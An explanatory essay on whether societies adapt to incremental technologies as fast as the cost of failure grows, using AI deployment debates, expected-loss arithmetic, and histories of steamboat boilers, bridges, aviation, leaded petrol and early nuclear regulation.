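# Whether society can adapt to gradual technological change as fast as the cost of failure grows

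## The question and how to measure it

Most dangerous technologies arrive in steps. Early steamboats, aircraft and nuclear reactors were small compared with later ones, and the people who built, used and regulated them learned from the failures of one generation of machines before they faced the next. Engineers and risk analysts have studied for decades how fast people learn this way. The harder question is whether they learn fast enough when each generation can do more damage than the last. Since about 2019, people have debated this mostly with artificial intelligence in mind, though much of the useful evidence comes from older machines.

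The dispute rests on two claims. The first is that small steps give people time to learn. Nobody can predict every way a new machine will break or criminals will misuse it. A society that meets a weak version first discovers these problems while the harm is still small, and it has better laws and some defences in place when the next version arrives. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, argued in 2023 that a gradual transition to powerful AI lets people decide what they want from it "while the stakes are relatively low". This reasoning leads to incremental deployment, in which a developer releases a series of increasingly capable systems and learns from the use of each. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

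The second claim is that each step increases the harm a failure can do. A more powerful machine does more damage when it goes wrong, and by then more people depend on it. The strongest form of the claim is that at some step a single failure will do more harm than anyone can recover from, leaving nobody to apply the lesson. OpenAI accepts much of this too. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states that the stakes grow as AI systems become more powerful, and describes risks ranging from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

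So a person can hold both claims at once, and many do. It helps to write the rates down because the remaining dispute is mostly about them.

### Steps, speed and adaptation

Progress is continuous when it makes no sudden jump above its earlier trend, and gradual when it is slow enough that each year differs only modestly from the one before. People often confuse the two, but a curve that doubles every three months is continuous without being gradual. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an essay on how AI might develop, gives the example of image generators, which went from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018 without any single project leaping far ahead of the others. A legislature that spent those four years on a law about forged photographs would have started when generated faces were crude and finished when they were nearly photorealistic.

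*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares gradual change to the face of Everest, where any two neighbouring points are at nearly the same height but skiing down is still dangerous. The essay discusses a forecast by researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years.

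The word "slow" has caused even more confusion. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a rise of AI that takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. A takeoff could be slow by Christiano's definition and still change the economy beyond recognition within one or two parliamentary terms.

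Technological progress sometimes jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The group searched where it expected large jumps, so finding ten does not show that they are common. The first claim is of little use when a jump occurs, because there was no intermediate step to learn from. Without a jump, people at least have the chance to react. *Continuity Assumptions*, another essay on AI development, points out that overseers in a continuous world can notice a critical variable starting to change faster and slow down or halt for a while, though they may not do so.

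Adaptation means changes outside the technology that reduce the harm a given capability does, such as new laws, defences, skills, habits or institutions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it in nearly these terms, holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how far they spread. The paper borrows the distinction between limiting a technology and adapting to it from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from building sea walls. Adaptation can be reactive, after the harm, or proactive, before it. The paper gives the example of British roads, where pedestrian collisions rose and then fell as speed limits and safety campaigns added to people's own growing caution.

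The adaptation lag is the time between a danger appearing and effective protection being in place. AI also has an adaptation buffer, which is the time between a capability first appearing at a leading developer and becoming widely and cheaply available. Defenders are ready by then if the buffer is longer than the lag, but not if it is shorter.

### Frequency, cost and expected loss

The basic accounting is a multiplication. The expected loss in a year is the number of failures expected in that year times the average cost of each, and the number of failures is itself the amount of use times the chance of failure per use:

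expected loss = amount of use × failure probability per use × cost per failure

Adaptation can reduce any of the three factors. Suppose criminals use AI to write phishing emails, which try to trick employees into giving up passwords, and each email counts as one use. Bernardi and colleagues give examples of how a company can respond. It can hide its staff's contact details, which reduces the number of attempts. It can train its staff, which lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft does less damage.

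The cost of failure means the harm done by one failure, not how often failures happen. Safety work often changes one without changing the other. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70% after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, but the distribution of losses per incident kept the same shape at its high end. A standard measure of reactor safety is core damage frequency, the estimated chance per reactor per year that the fuel overheats and suffers severe damage. It doesn't measure how much harm a meltdown would do.

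### A worked example

If the use of a technology doubles every year, cumulative use also doubles each year. People learn from experience, so assume the chance of failure per use is proportional to cumulative use raised to the power −b. With b = 0.5, each doubling multiplies the chance of failure by 2 to the power −0.5, or about 0.71. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the same conversion for manufacturing costs, where an exponent of this size means that costs fall by about 29% with every doubling.

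If the cost per failure grows by a factor of g each year, loss per use changes by a factor of 0.71g a year. Total loss changes by a factor of 1.41g a year, because use doubles each year.

If g is 1.2, so that failures get 20% more costly each year, the loss per use falls by 15% a year. Total loss rises by 70% a year. If g is 2, both rise: loss per use by 41% a year, while total loss nearly triples. With some invented starting values, ten years look like this:

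| | Start | After ten years, g = 1.2 | After ten years, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1 million | 1.02 billion | 1.02 billion |
| Chance of failure per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 320,000 |
| Failures per year | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Cost per failure | $1,000 | $6,190 | $1.02 million |
| Loss per use | 10 cents | 1.9 cents | $3.20 |
| Total loss per year | $100,000 | $19.8 million | $3.28 billion |

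In the middle case, the manufacturer can truthfully report that its product is five times safer per use than a decade ago, while an insurer who pays for all the accidents can truthfully report that they cost about 200 times as much. Safety per use has improved while overall safety has worsened, and many arguments about whether a technology is getting safer are between people looking at different rows of this table.

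Which row matters depends on the purpose. If each use brings a steady benefit, a rising total loss can be worth accepting, because the total benefit has grown a thousandfold and the total loss only two-hundredfold. A traveller deciding whether to board cares about the loss per trip. The total matters to whoever has to absorb it, such as a hospital system or a state, whose capacity to absorb losses probably doesn't double every year.

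A value of b = 0.5 is within the range that NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, gives as typical for industrial products during reliability tests, which is 0.3 to 0.6. In its worked example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours, with three failures in the first 43 hours and only two in the last 500. The fitted exponent is about 0.52. Ten failures are enough to show that the system has improved, but the estimated time between failures is now 310 hours with an 80% confidence interval from 158 to 549, which is too wide to show how safe the system has become.

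The conclusion about totals holds for any exponent b in NIST's range. At 0.3, loss per use falls only if the cost per failure grows by less than 23% a year, and at 0.6 the limit is 52%. The yearly number of failures still rises, by 62% at 0.3 and 32% at 0.6. With b at 0.5, total loss would stay level only if the cost per failure fell by 29% a year.

The power law may overstate how fast a society learns. It comes from tests in which engineers look for faults and fix them, and a whole society is rarely so attentive. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, a paper in NASA's technical reports collection, objects that the usual model assumes improvement throughout the test, when more often it stops. Theories of human error also suggest that learning has limits. *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk* (2009) starts from the single assumption that people learn from their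 mistakes as they gain experience, and Duffey and Ha, in *Predicting Risk and Human Reliability*, conclude that this type of learning has a floor, a failure probability that more experience will not reduce. Once a technology reaches its floor, loss per use grows by a factor of g each year. If g = 1.2, the 15% yearly fall becomes a 20% yearly rise.

Something similar happens if use levels off. After ten years of constant use, the eleventh year adds only a tenth to total experience and cuts the failure probability by less than 5%. If the cost per failure grows faster than this, learning no longer offsets the growth.

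The example also leaves out the adaptation lag. A defence that is designed for failures of today's size and takes three years to build will face failures 1.7 times as costly if g is 1.2, and eight times as costly if g is 2.

### Where the formula stops

Expected loss is an average, so it can hide how the damage is distributed. The 3,200 failures in the last column could cost about a million dollars each, or one could cost three billion and the rest almost nothing. For this reason, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding text of modern risk analysis, objects to defining risk as probability times consequence, which treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever their products match. It prefers "probability *and* consequence", meaning a list of what could happen, with the likelihood and damage of each item. An analyst can draw this list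 as a curve showing the chance of a loss larger than any given size.

Using a curve fixes the problem with the average, but not a deeper problem with the learning term. The failure probability falls because people survive each failure, study it and try again. An irrecoverable failure is so large that nobody is left able to correct the mistake. The record ends there, with no further learning for the exponent b to describe.

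Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) distinguishes endurable harms from terminal ones. Even a conventional world war counts as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. For terminal harms on a global scale, Bostrom held that trial and error is unworkable and that people have to act on foresight instead. Irrecoverable failures can also happen gradually. One of Bostrom's categories, "whimpers", covers a civilisation that loses what it values step by step and cannot get it back.

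Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, explain the point through gambling. Ruin is an absorbing barrier, meaning that a player who hits it cannot return to the game. They go on to treat the harm from global ruin as infinite, so that any real chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. This is hard to accept as it stands, because it makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin as unacceptable as a one-in-ten chance. Taleb and colleagues reduce this problem by treating some risks as practically zero. They also argue, without relying on infinite harm, that methods that wait for evidence of harm cannot work for ruin, because the evidence would come too late.

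For irrecoverable failures, the relevant measure is the chance of getting through the whole period without one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI development, adds up the hazard over time in this way, and a total hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Learning in the model comes from safety research, so it does not have to wait for accidents. A year of research at the standard effort multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36, though this number is an assumption. The model does show that the optimist needs some way to learn about the largest failure other than by suffering it.

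The best candidate is a warning shot, which is a smaller failure of the same type that society can survive but that is serious enough to change behaviour.

### How the dispute came to centre on AI

Physics limits how much harm most technologies can do when they fail. A boiler explosion kills people nearby, and even a reactor accident, which Taleb and colleagues class as comparatively limited harm, leaves other countries able to learn from it. Nobody has shown a comparable limit for AI, and its developers release new versions to a very large public at short intervals. OpenAI once expected a single decisive moment in AI development and, in keeping with that view, at first withheld its GPT-2 language model. It later came to see AI development as a continuous series of systems, each providing lessons for the next. Critics answered that some lessons come too late, and some of them want pacing,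 which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work and institutions can catch up.

A 2025 exchange shows where the two sides disagree. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak (2025) argued that continuous progress gives humanity more than one chance, because failures would grow in size well before one killed everybody. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book Barak was responding to, replied that however smooth the progress, people must still apply lessons from failures they could observe to a failure that "kills the observer".

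## Steamboats, bridges, aircraft and leaded petrol: how earlier societies adapted

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the name "cultural lag" to the delay between the arrival of a new machine and the adjustment of institutions to it. Ogburn argued that inventions accumulate faster and faster, because each one is raw material for others, and that laws, schools and families adjust afterwards. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes this delay as a period of disequilibrium. A 1924 review of Ogburn's book, also titled *Social Change*, gives the example of industrialisation, which disrupted family life until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws caught up.

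The claim is almost impossible to refute when stated this generally, because a law on boilers could only come after boilers existed. It becomes more useful when someone measures how long each lag lasted and asks why some lasted much longer than others.

### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats began exploding in 1816, and by 1852 the explosions had killed thousands of people, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002). Congress first took up the subject in 1824, after the Aetna blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people. Members discussed banning high-pressure engines, but the proposal died because the session was nearly over and they had virtually no information about engines or boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

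It took another twelve years to get the information. In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis, killing about 60, and the Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Its team experimented from 1831 to 1836 and even blew up boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. It also showed that a boiler can burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowers the pressure, contrary to the accepted theory that this caused explosions. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that apart from its journal the Institute printed only 500 copies of the findings, and few people on the rivers knew of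 them. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of long abstracts.

The first law came in 1838, after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151. Inspectors had to check every boiler twice a year, but the law gave no criteria for passing one. An inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner, so inspectors were unlikely to report many bad boilers. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

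The U.S. Congress passed a second law in August 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law. That seems high, because Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in the whole of 1852. Stein (1992) records in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* that the government paid the inspectors under the new law and that nine supervising inspectors oversaw them. The inspectors licensed pilots and engineers, and tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, where the crew couldn't tamper with it. A passenger steamboat that did not meet the new rules could not get its papers.

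The adaptation lag, from the first steamboat explosions to effective inspection, was 36 years. Congress took up the problem after eight years, passed a law 14 years later and passed a good one 14 years after that. The Franklin Institute's results were in print for the last 16 of those 36 years. Traffic on the western rivers grew about fortyfold between 1825 and 1852.

Langlois and colleagues give yearly traffic and the explosions and deaths per mile, enough to calculate each factor of the expected loss separately. The table compares the eight years up to each law with the eight years after the second law.

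| Western rivers | 1831–1838 | 1845–1852 | 1853–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-miles per year | 374 million | 1,504 million | 2,594 million |
| Explosions per year | 7.9 | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Deaths per explosion | 11.7 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Deaths per year | 92 | 149 | 72 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 246 | 99 | 28 |

Between the first two periods, travel became 60% safer per mile, but yearly deaths rose by 62%, much as in the invented example with g = 1.2. After 1852, yearly deaths halved even though traffic kept growing. Unlike in the invented example, deaths per failure stayed at about 12 throughout, so learning and inspection only had to reduce failures per mile faster than traffic grew.

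How much the law contributed to this is disputed. Langlois and colleagues found that explosions per mile were falling long before either law, contrary to the traditional account of an unregulated industry out of control until Congress stepped in. The decline came as mechanics made one small improvement after another, such as the "doctor" pump, which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. The 1838 law had no measurable effect, but the 1852 law had a large one. There were 47 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with about 130 if the earlier trend had continued. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to six explosions against roughly ten expected, so the law may mostly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research did more for safety than federal rules. That may be right,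 but their regression has no variable for the research, so it doesn't show whether it is.

### Bridges and the effect of success

In the years before 1852, a steamboat boiler exploded about once a month on the western rivers. Major bridge collapses are far rarer, and engineers have drawn some odd lessons from the years between them.

Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of structural accidents in 1977, and Brady summarises their argument in *The 30-year failure cycle*. Among 143 accidents, they picked out a series of famous collapses in which engineers had followed the accepted method of their day but used a proven type of bridge in new conditions. A designer, they wrote, "simply extended the design method once too often", and some factor that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive in large ones.

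The River Dee bridge of 1846 had cast-iron beams braced by wrought iron and spanned almost 100 feet, the longest of its type. The government's inspector disliked the type, but the engineer Henry Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), quotes a historian who thought the inspector passed the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be standing up well. It fell in 1847. The Quebec Bridge was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, almost 100 feet longer than that of the Forth Bridge in Scotland. It collapsed during construction in 1907, and 11 of the 86 workers on it survived.

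The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the best example of how engineers become less cautious after success. Wind had wrecked several early suspension bridges, so in the mid-nineteenth century John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays. These worked so well that after a few decades designers no longer thought much about wind. They left out the stays, which they thought redundant, and made decks lighter and narrower. Other slender bridges had already begun to move in the wind when a 42-mile-per-hour wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940. It was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as that bridge. Its replacement has stiffening trusses.

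This is a problem for the learning curve in the previous section, because each use makes the next one a little safer only while the next use resembles the earlier ones. Decades of steady, heavy bridges made engineers increasingly confident but taught them almost nothing about how a light, narrow one would behave. The inspector at the Dee also had a growing record of success, which persuaded him to approve a bridge he distrusted.

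Sibly and Walker's cases don't all fit their pattern equally well. The Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in a storm in 1879 with a train carrying 75 passengers, sounds more like a case of ordinary bad engineering. It was the longest bridge in the world, but Petroski points out that none of its spans went beyond engineers' experience at the time. Its engineer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it, and the president of the court of inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained.

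The collapses of 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970 also came about 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker raised this pattern for discussion and suggested that one generation of engineers might fail to teach the next the reasons for its rules. Five dates are weak evidence for a cycle. The next disaster would have been due around 2000, and the best candidates were two new footbridges, in London and Paris, that swayed alarmingly and had to close for repairs. Petroski counts them as a match, although neither collapsed. The 1970 collapses also fit the explanation poorly. Firth, in *Learning from history*, writes that steel box girders were still fairly new when the collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne killed 35 people and that of the Cleddau Bridge in Wales killed four. Many designers had adopted them during the 1960s, so a generation had hardly had time to forget anything. Engineers can go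 beyond their experience by building faster than they learn, as well as by forgetting earlier lessons.

### Commercial aviation

Airliners are the best example for optimists about adaptation. Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, the first full year of the jet age, and fewer than five by 1969, according to Boeing figures cited in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three fatal accidents in 33.1 million departures for 2025, or 0.09 per million. It excludes Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. Including that crash raises the rate to 0.12, still almost 300 times lower than in 1959.

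Aircraft grew in the meantime, from fewer than 200 seats in the first jets to around 500 in an Airbus A380. Yet Boeing's totals work out at about 50 deaths per fatal accident from 1959 to 2015 and 38 in the ten years since, or 45 including Air India 171. As with the steamboats, the average harm per failure stayed roughly level while failures became rarer.

Deaths can still rise in a year when accidents become rarer, because one large crash can outweigh the improvement. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported that the fatal accident rate for scheduled flights fell from 0.27 per million in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. One crash accounted for 260 of the 2025 deaths.

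Traffic also grew much more slowly than in the invented example, where use doubled every year. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives 8.3 million jet flights in 1975, 15.8 million in 1995 and 30.7 million in 2015, so flights took about 20 years to double. Airlines could replace most of a generation of aircraft in that time. In Boeing's figures, the number of fatal accidents, not just the rate, fell by about half between the last two decades.

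Several institutions use crashes to make aircraft safer. An annex to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it, in order to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame. Many countries give this job to a body independent of both the airlines and the regulator, since either may be at fault. Airlines and crews must also report serious incidents in which nobody died. Confidential schemes let pilots describe their own mistakes, and the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit founded in 1945, set up the first international one. A regulator must certify an aircraft's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. If an investigation later finds a fault, the regulator can order the same repair on every aircraft of that type.

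For example, crews were flying sound aircraft into mountains because they had lost track of where they were. Manufacturers added better navigation displays and a system that warns of approaching terrain, and Airbus reports that the rate of such accidents was 87% lower in the third generation of jets than in the second. Airbus has an interest in this comparison because it sells new aircraft. The comparison is also partly between decades, and crew training improved over that time. From the 1980s, airlines routinely taught crews to work together and challenge one another's mistakes. The fall is too large to be all training, but these figures don't show how much the equipment contributed.

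IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that countries completed reports as the convention requires for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. In Africa the share was 19%, and African airlines had about six times the world's average accident rate in 2025. The missing reports may not explain that higher rate, because poor countries may lack money both for investigators and for many other safety measures.

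Ogburn's lag is hard to find here. Accidents with earlier, smaller aircraft had led people to set up the convention and the Flight Safety Foundation more than a decade before jets began to carry large numbers of passengers. Advocates of small steps have this kind of adaptation in mind.

### Leaded petrol

Societies need more than time to adapt to a technology, as leaded petrol shows. It went on sale in the early 1920s and hardly changed for decades. Car and chemical companies knew from the beginning that the additive, tetraethyl lead, was poisonous, according to Gizmodo's *The World Is Officially Free of Leaded Gasoline*.

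The danger to factory workers did get a quick response. At the Bayway refinery in New Jersey, which opened in 1924, 32 of 49 workers were reportedly hospitalised and five died, according to The Drive's *Leaded Gasoline Finally Banned Worldwide After Last Country Uses Up Its Supply*. They had breathed vapour from the lead additive in a building nicknamed the "looney gas building". Companies tightened safety in their factories, and a federal panel looked into the additive in 1926.

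Leaded petrol stayed on sale. Motorists and their neighbours were breathing far smaller amounts of lead, and no doctor could trace a particular child's learning difficulties to a particular car. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* describes how early public health concerns were dismissed for lack of evidence, and dates the first clinical studies showing harm to 1969. The evidence was thin partly because companies with money at stake worked to cast doubt on the harm. General Motors and others funded studies to give the false impression that the fuel was safe, according to Green Car Reports' *Why did the world use leaded gas*.

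Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, more than 60 years after it went on sale. Algeria, the last country to use it, ran out in 2021. Leaded petrol still made up more than half of the world petrol market in 1996, but its share was negligible by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. Replacing a fuel sold worldwide thus took about a decade once most governments wanted it. In the United States, lead in the air fell by 98% between 1980 and 2014, according to an Environmental Protection Agency figure quoted in Spokesman-Recorder's *Leaded gasoline says a final farewell in Algeria, the world's last holdout* (2021). The agency credits its other lead rules as well as the change in petrol.

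The delay was very expensive. The United Nations estimates that the phase-out saves $2.44 trillion a year and has prevented more than 1.2 million premature deaths (KPBS, 2021). The dollar figure includes savings from a fall in crime, which is hard to attribute to lead with much confidence. But even if the UN's estimates were ten times too high, the harm would still far exceed that of every boiler explosion and jet crash in this section combined.

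### Which failures people learn from

The same substance killed factory workers and harmed the public, but the companies responded to the workers' deaths within a few years and resisted action on the public harm for decades. The speed of the technology cannot explain the difference. Everyone could see the factory deaths and tell what caused them, as with boiler explosions and plane crashes. Nobody demands a remedy for failures they can't see, and when failures can't be traced to a cause, those responsible can keep denying that a remedy is needed, more easily if they also fund the research.

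The frequency of failures also matters, because people forget a lesson if nothing repeats it. Bridge engineers forgot about wind during a long run of success. Airline crashes are now about as rare as major bridge collapses once were, at a handful a year worldwide, but aviation has kept learning by studying smaller events. ICAO counted 85 accidents in 2025, of which only four were fatal, so investigators could also learn from 81 in which nobody died. Reactor accidents offer far fewer such lessons.

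Each failure was also limited in size. Boiler explosions killed about 12 people on average and fatal jet accidents about 50, and these averages barely rose over decades of growth. Even lead, which did enormous harm in total, did it over a century, and people were still able to study it and ban it. Steamboat owners, engineers and airlines could learn late because there was always another boat, bridge or aircraft to apply the lesson to.

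## Nuclear power from 1942 to 1979: reactors grew faster than operating experience

The first American regulators of nuclear reactors decided from the start that they could not learn from disasters as steamboat owners had. Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired the government's first reactor safety committee from 1947, reasoned that an error in building a car might kill ten people and an error in building an aircraft might kill 150. A reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. Teller concluded that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic" (quoted in Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984).

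So the committee asked designers to describe the worst accident they could imagine and show that it could not happen. Its members then tried to think of a worse one. The first engineer on the committee thought safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties. The engineer's objection still applied for the next thirty years, because reactor builders had plenty of theory but very little experience with the reactors they were selling.

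### Chicago Pile-1

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei with neutrons. Each split releases more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The reaction dies away if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows exponentially if it causes more than one. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in stops the reaction.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in 1942 by stacking 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide in a rackets court under a University of Chicago stadium. They pulled a control rod out in steps, and at each step the radioactivity rose and levelled off. On 2 December Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, and then Fermi shut the pile down. This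 account follows *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI.

The climb was slow because a small share of the neutrons come out late, some of them more than a minute after the atom splits. As long as the reaction depends on these late neutrons, people have time to respond. Fermi took the pile 0.06% above the level at which the reaction could sustain itself. At about 0.65% above, the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons, and power can shoot up before anyone reacts. McCullough, Mills and Teller calculated in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* that one percentage point beyond that limit, a large reactor's power would grow a thousandfold in 0.7 seconds.

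Small steps alone would not have protected Chicago, because the dangerous step was only slightly larger than the useful one, but Fermi knew roughly where the dangerous one lay. General Leslie Groves, who directed the atomic bomb project, had ordered a building for the experiment outside the city, but construction fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge at the university, avoided asking its president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. The team also feared that Germany might build a bomb first.

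*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding but concedes that he could have been wrong. It gives the example of Castle Bravo, a later American bomb test that exploded with three times the expected force because the designers wrongly assumed that one ingredient was inert.

### Distance, then containment

Control rods stop atoms from splitting, but the radioactive fragments of atoms that have already split, called fission products, keep giving off heat as they decay. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, puts this decay heat at about 7% of full power at the moment of shutdown. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, therefore still produces about 210 megawatts of heat at that moment. If the cooling water drains away, this heat can melt the core, which holds the fuel, and release the fission products.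 McCullough and colleagues calculated that a day after shutdown, even a 60-megawatt power station would contain as much radioactivity as about 300 tons of radium.

Teller's committee relied first on distance. By 1948, according to Mazuzan and Walker, it had a rule of thumb for the empty zone around a reactor:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

The rule assumed that half of the fission products escaped in a cloud and that a person at the edge of the zone received 300 roentgens, an extremely severe dose. A 10-megawatt test reactor needed a zone with a radius of one mile, and a 3,000-megawatt reactor needed a radius of about 17 miles. The zone's area grows in proportion to the reactor's power, so the larger reactor would need about 940 square miles. The committee was trying to keep the harm from an accident roughly level as reactors grew.

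Electricity companies wanted to build reactors near their customers because long power lines are expensive. General Electric's designers offered a solution by enclosing a navy test reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. This sealed structure, called containment, was strong enough to hold whatever escaped from the reactor, and almost every later American power reactor had one. The Indian Point plant, 24 miles from New York City, had two layers. Containment let companies build reactors where the old rule would have forbidden them.

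Nobody could say how much a containment building reduced the distance needed between a reactor and the public. In 1958 the safety committee, by now the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed a small plant near Elk River, Minnesota. In the company's own worst-case calculation, a person at the site boundary would receive a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem (a unit of radiation's biological effect). Clifford Beck, who led the government's review of reactor hazards, worried about any dose above 200 rem. The committee approved the site on condition that the containment met its leakage limit and more land was acquired for the plant.

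*Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the government from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, called numerical limits for sites premature. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, nevertheless set out guides for choosing sites in its own *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962). The AEC expected experience at licensed plants to show how well safety equipment could substitute for isolation, according to the text of the rule kept by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This plan would have been sensible if companies had kept building plants of the same size, but they built larger ones.

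### What an accident would cost, and who would pay

In 1957 private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but reactor builders thought it was too little. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), a General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government provided additional cover. The Price-Anderson Act of that year added $500 million and capped liability at the total of $560 million, though Congress could approve more compensation for victims. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry an unlimited government commitment.

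Congress had also asked for a study of what an accident might do, which Brookhaven National Laboratory produced in 1957 as WASH-740. The study assumed that a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts lost its coolant and that the emergency cooling and containment both failed. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, of which the new insurance would have covered 8%. The AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident, and their answers came to around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

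When Congress asked for an update in 1964, the AEC hoped that seven years of research would lower the estimates. They rose instead, mainly because reactors had become larger. Brookhaven's scientists modelled a 1,000-megawatt power station and refused to count on unproven safety equipment. They estimated that an accident could cause up to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

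The 1965 study estimated 13 times as many deaths as the 1957 study and 2.4 times as much damage. Over eight years, that is growth of 38% a year for deaths and 12% for damage. These rates are rough estimates of g, the yearly growth in the cost of failure in the worked example at the beginning. However, both studies describe imagined worst cases, and no accident had tested either.

The AEC also hired a firm, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate the probability. It had records of about 1,500 reactor-years from American reactors of many types and could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. This is about what elementary statistics gives for a clean record of that length. If the true chance were one in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be:

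(1 − 1/500)^1,500 ≈ 0.05

By the same arithmetic, showing that the chance is below one in a million takes about 3 million reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 1,000 reactors running for 3,000 years. A second method combined expert judgement with data on equipment failures and gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered these estimates useless.

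The AEC decided not to publish the report. It sent Congress a two-page letter saying that accidents had become less likely but could have greater consequences, and left out the numbers. Industry representatives had discussed the drafts with the AEC, but when David Pesonen, a campaigner against a Californian plant, asked for the report, Commissioner John Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Walker argues that engineers lost little from the suppression, since anyone could see that a larger reactor would do more damage if every safeguard failed. He may be right, but towns and members of Congress were deciding on sites and liability using published figures for a reactor about a sixth of the size.

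Earlier that year Palfrey had argued for publication. The AEC was considering reactors inside cities while insisting that the industry still needed government insurance. Palfrey told the other commissioners that the AEC was in effect calling the risk small enough for the public but too large for the manufacturers. Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act in 1965 anyway. After eight years without a serious accident at a commercial plant, the private insurers raised their offer by only $14 million.

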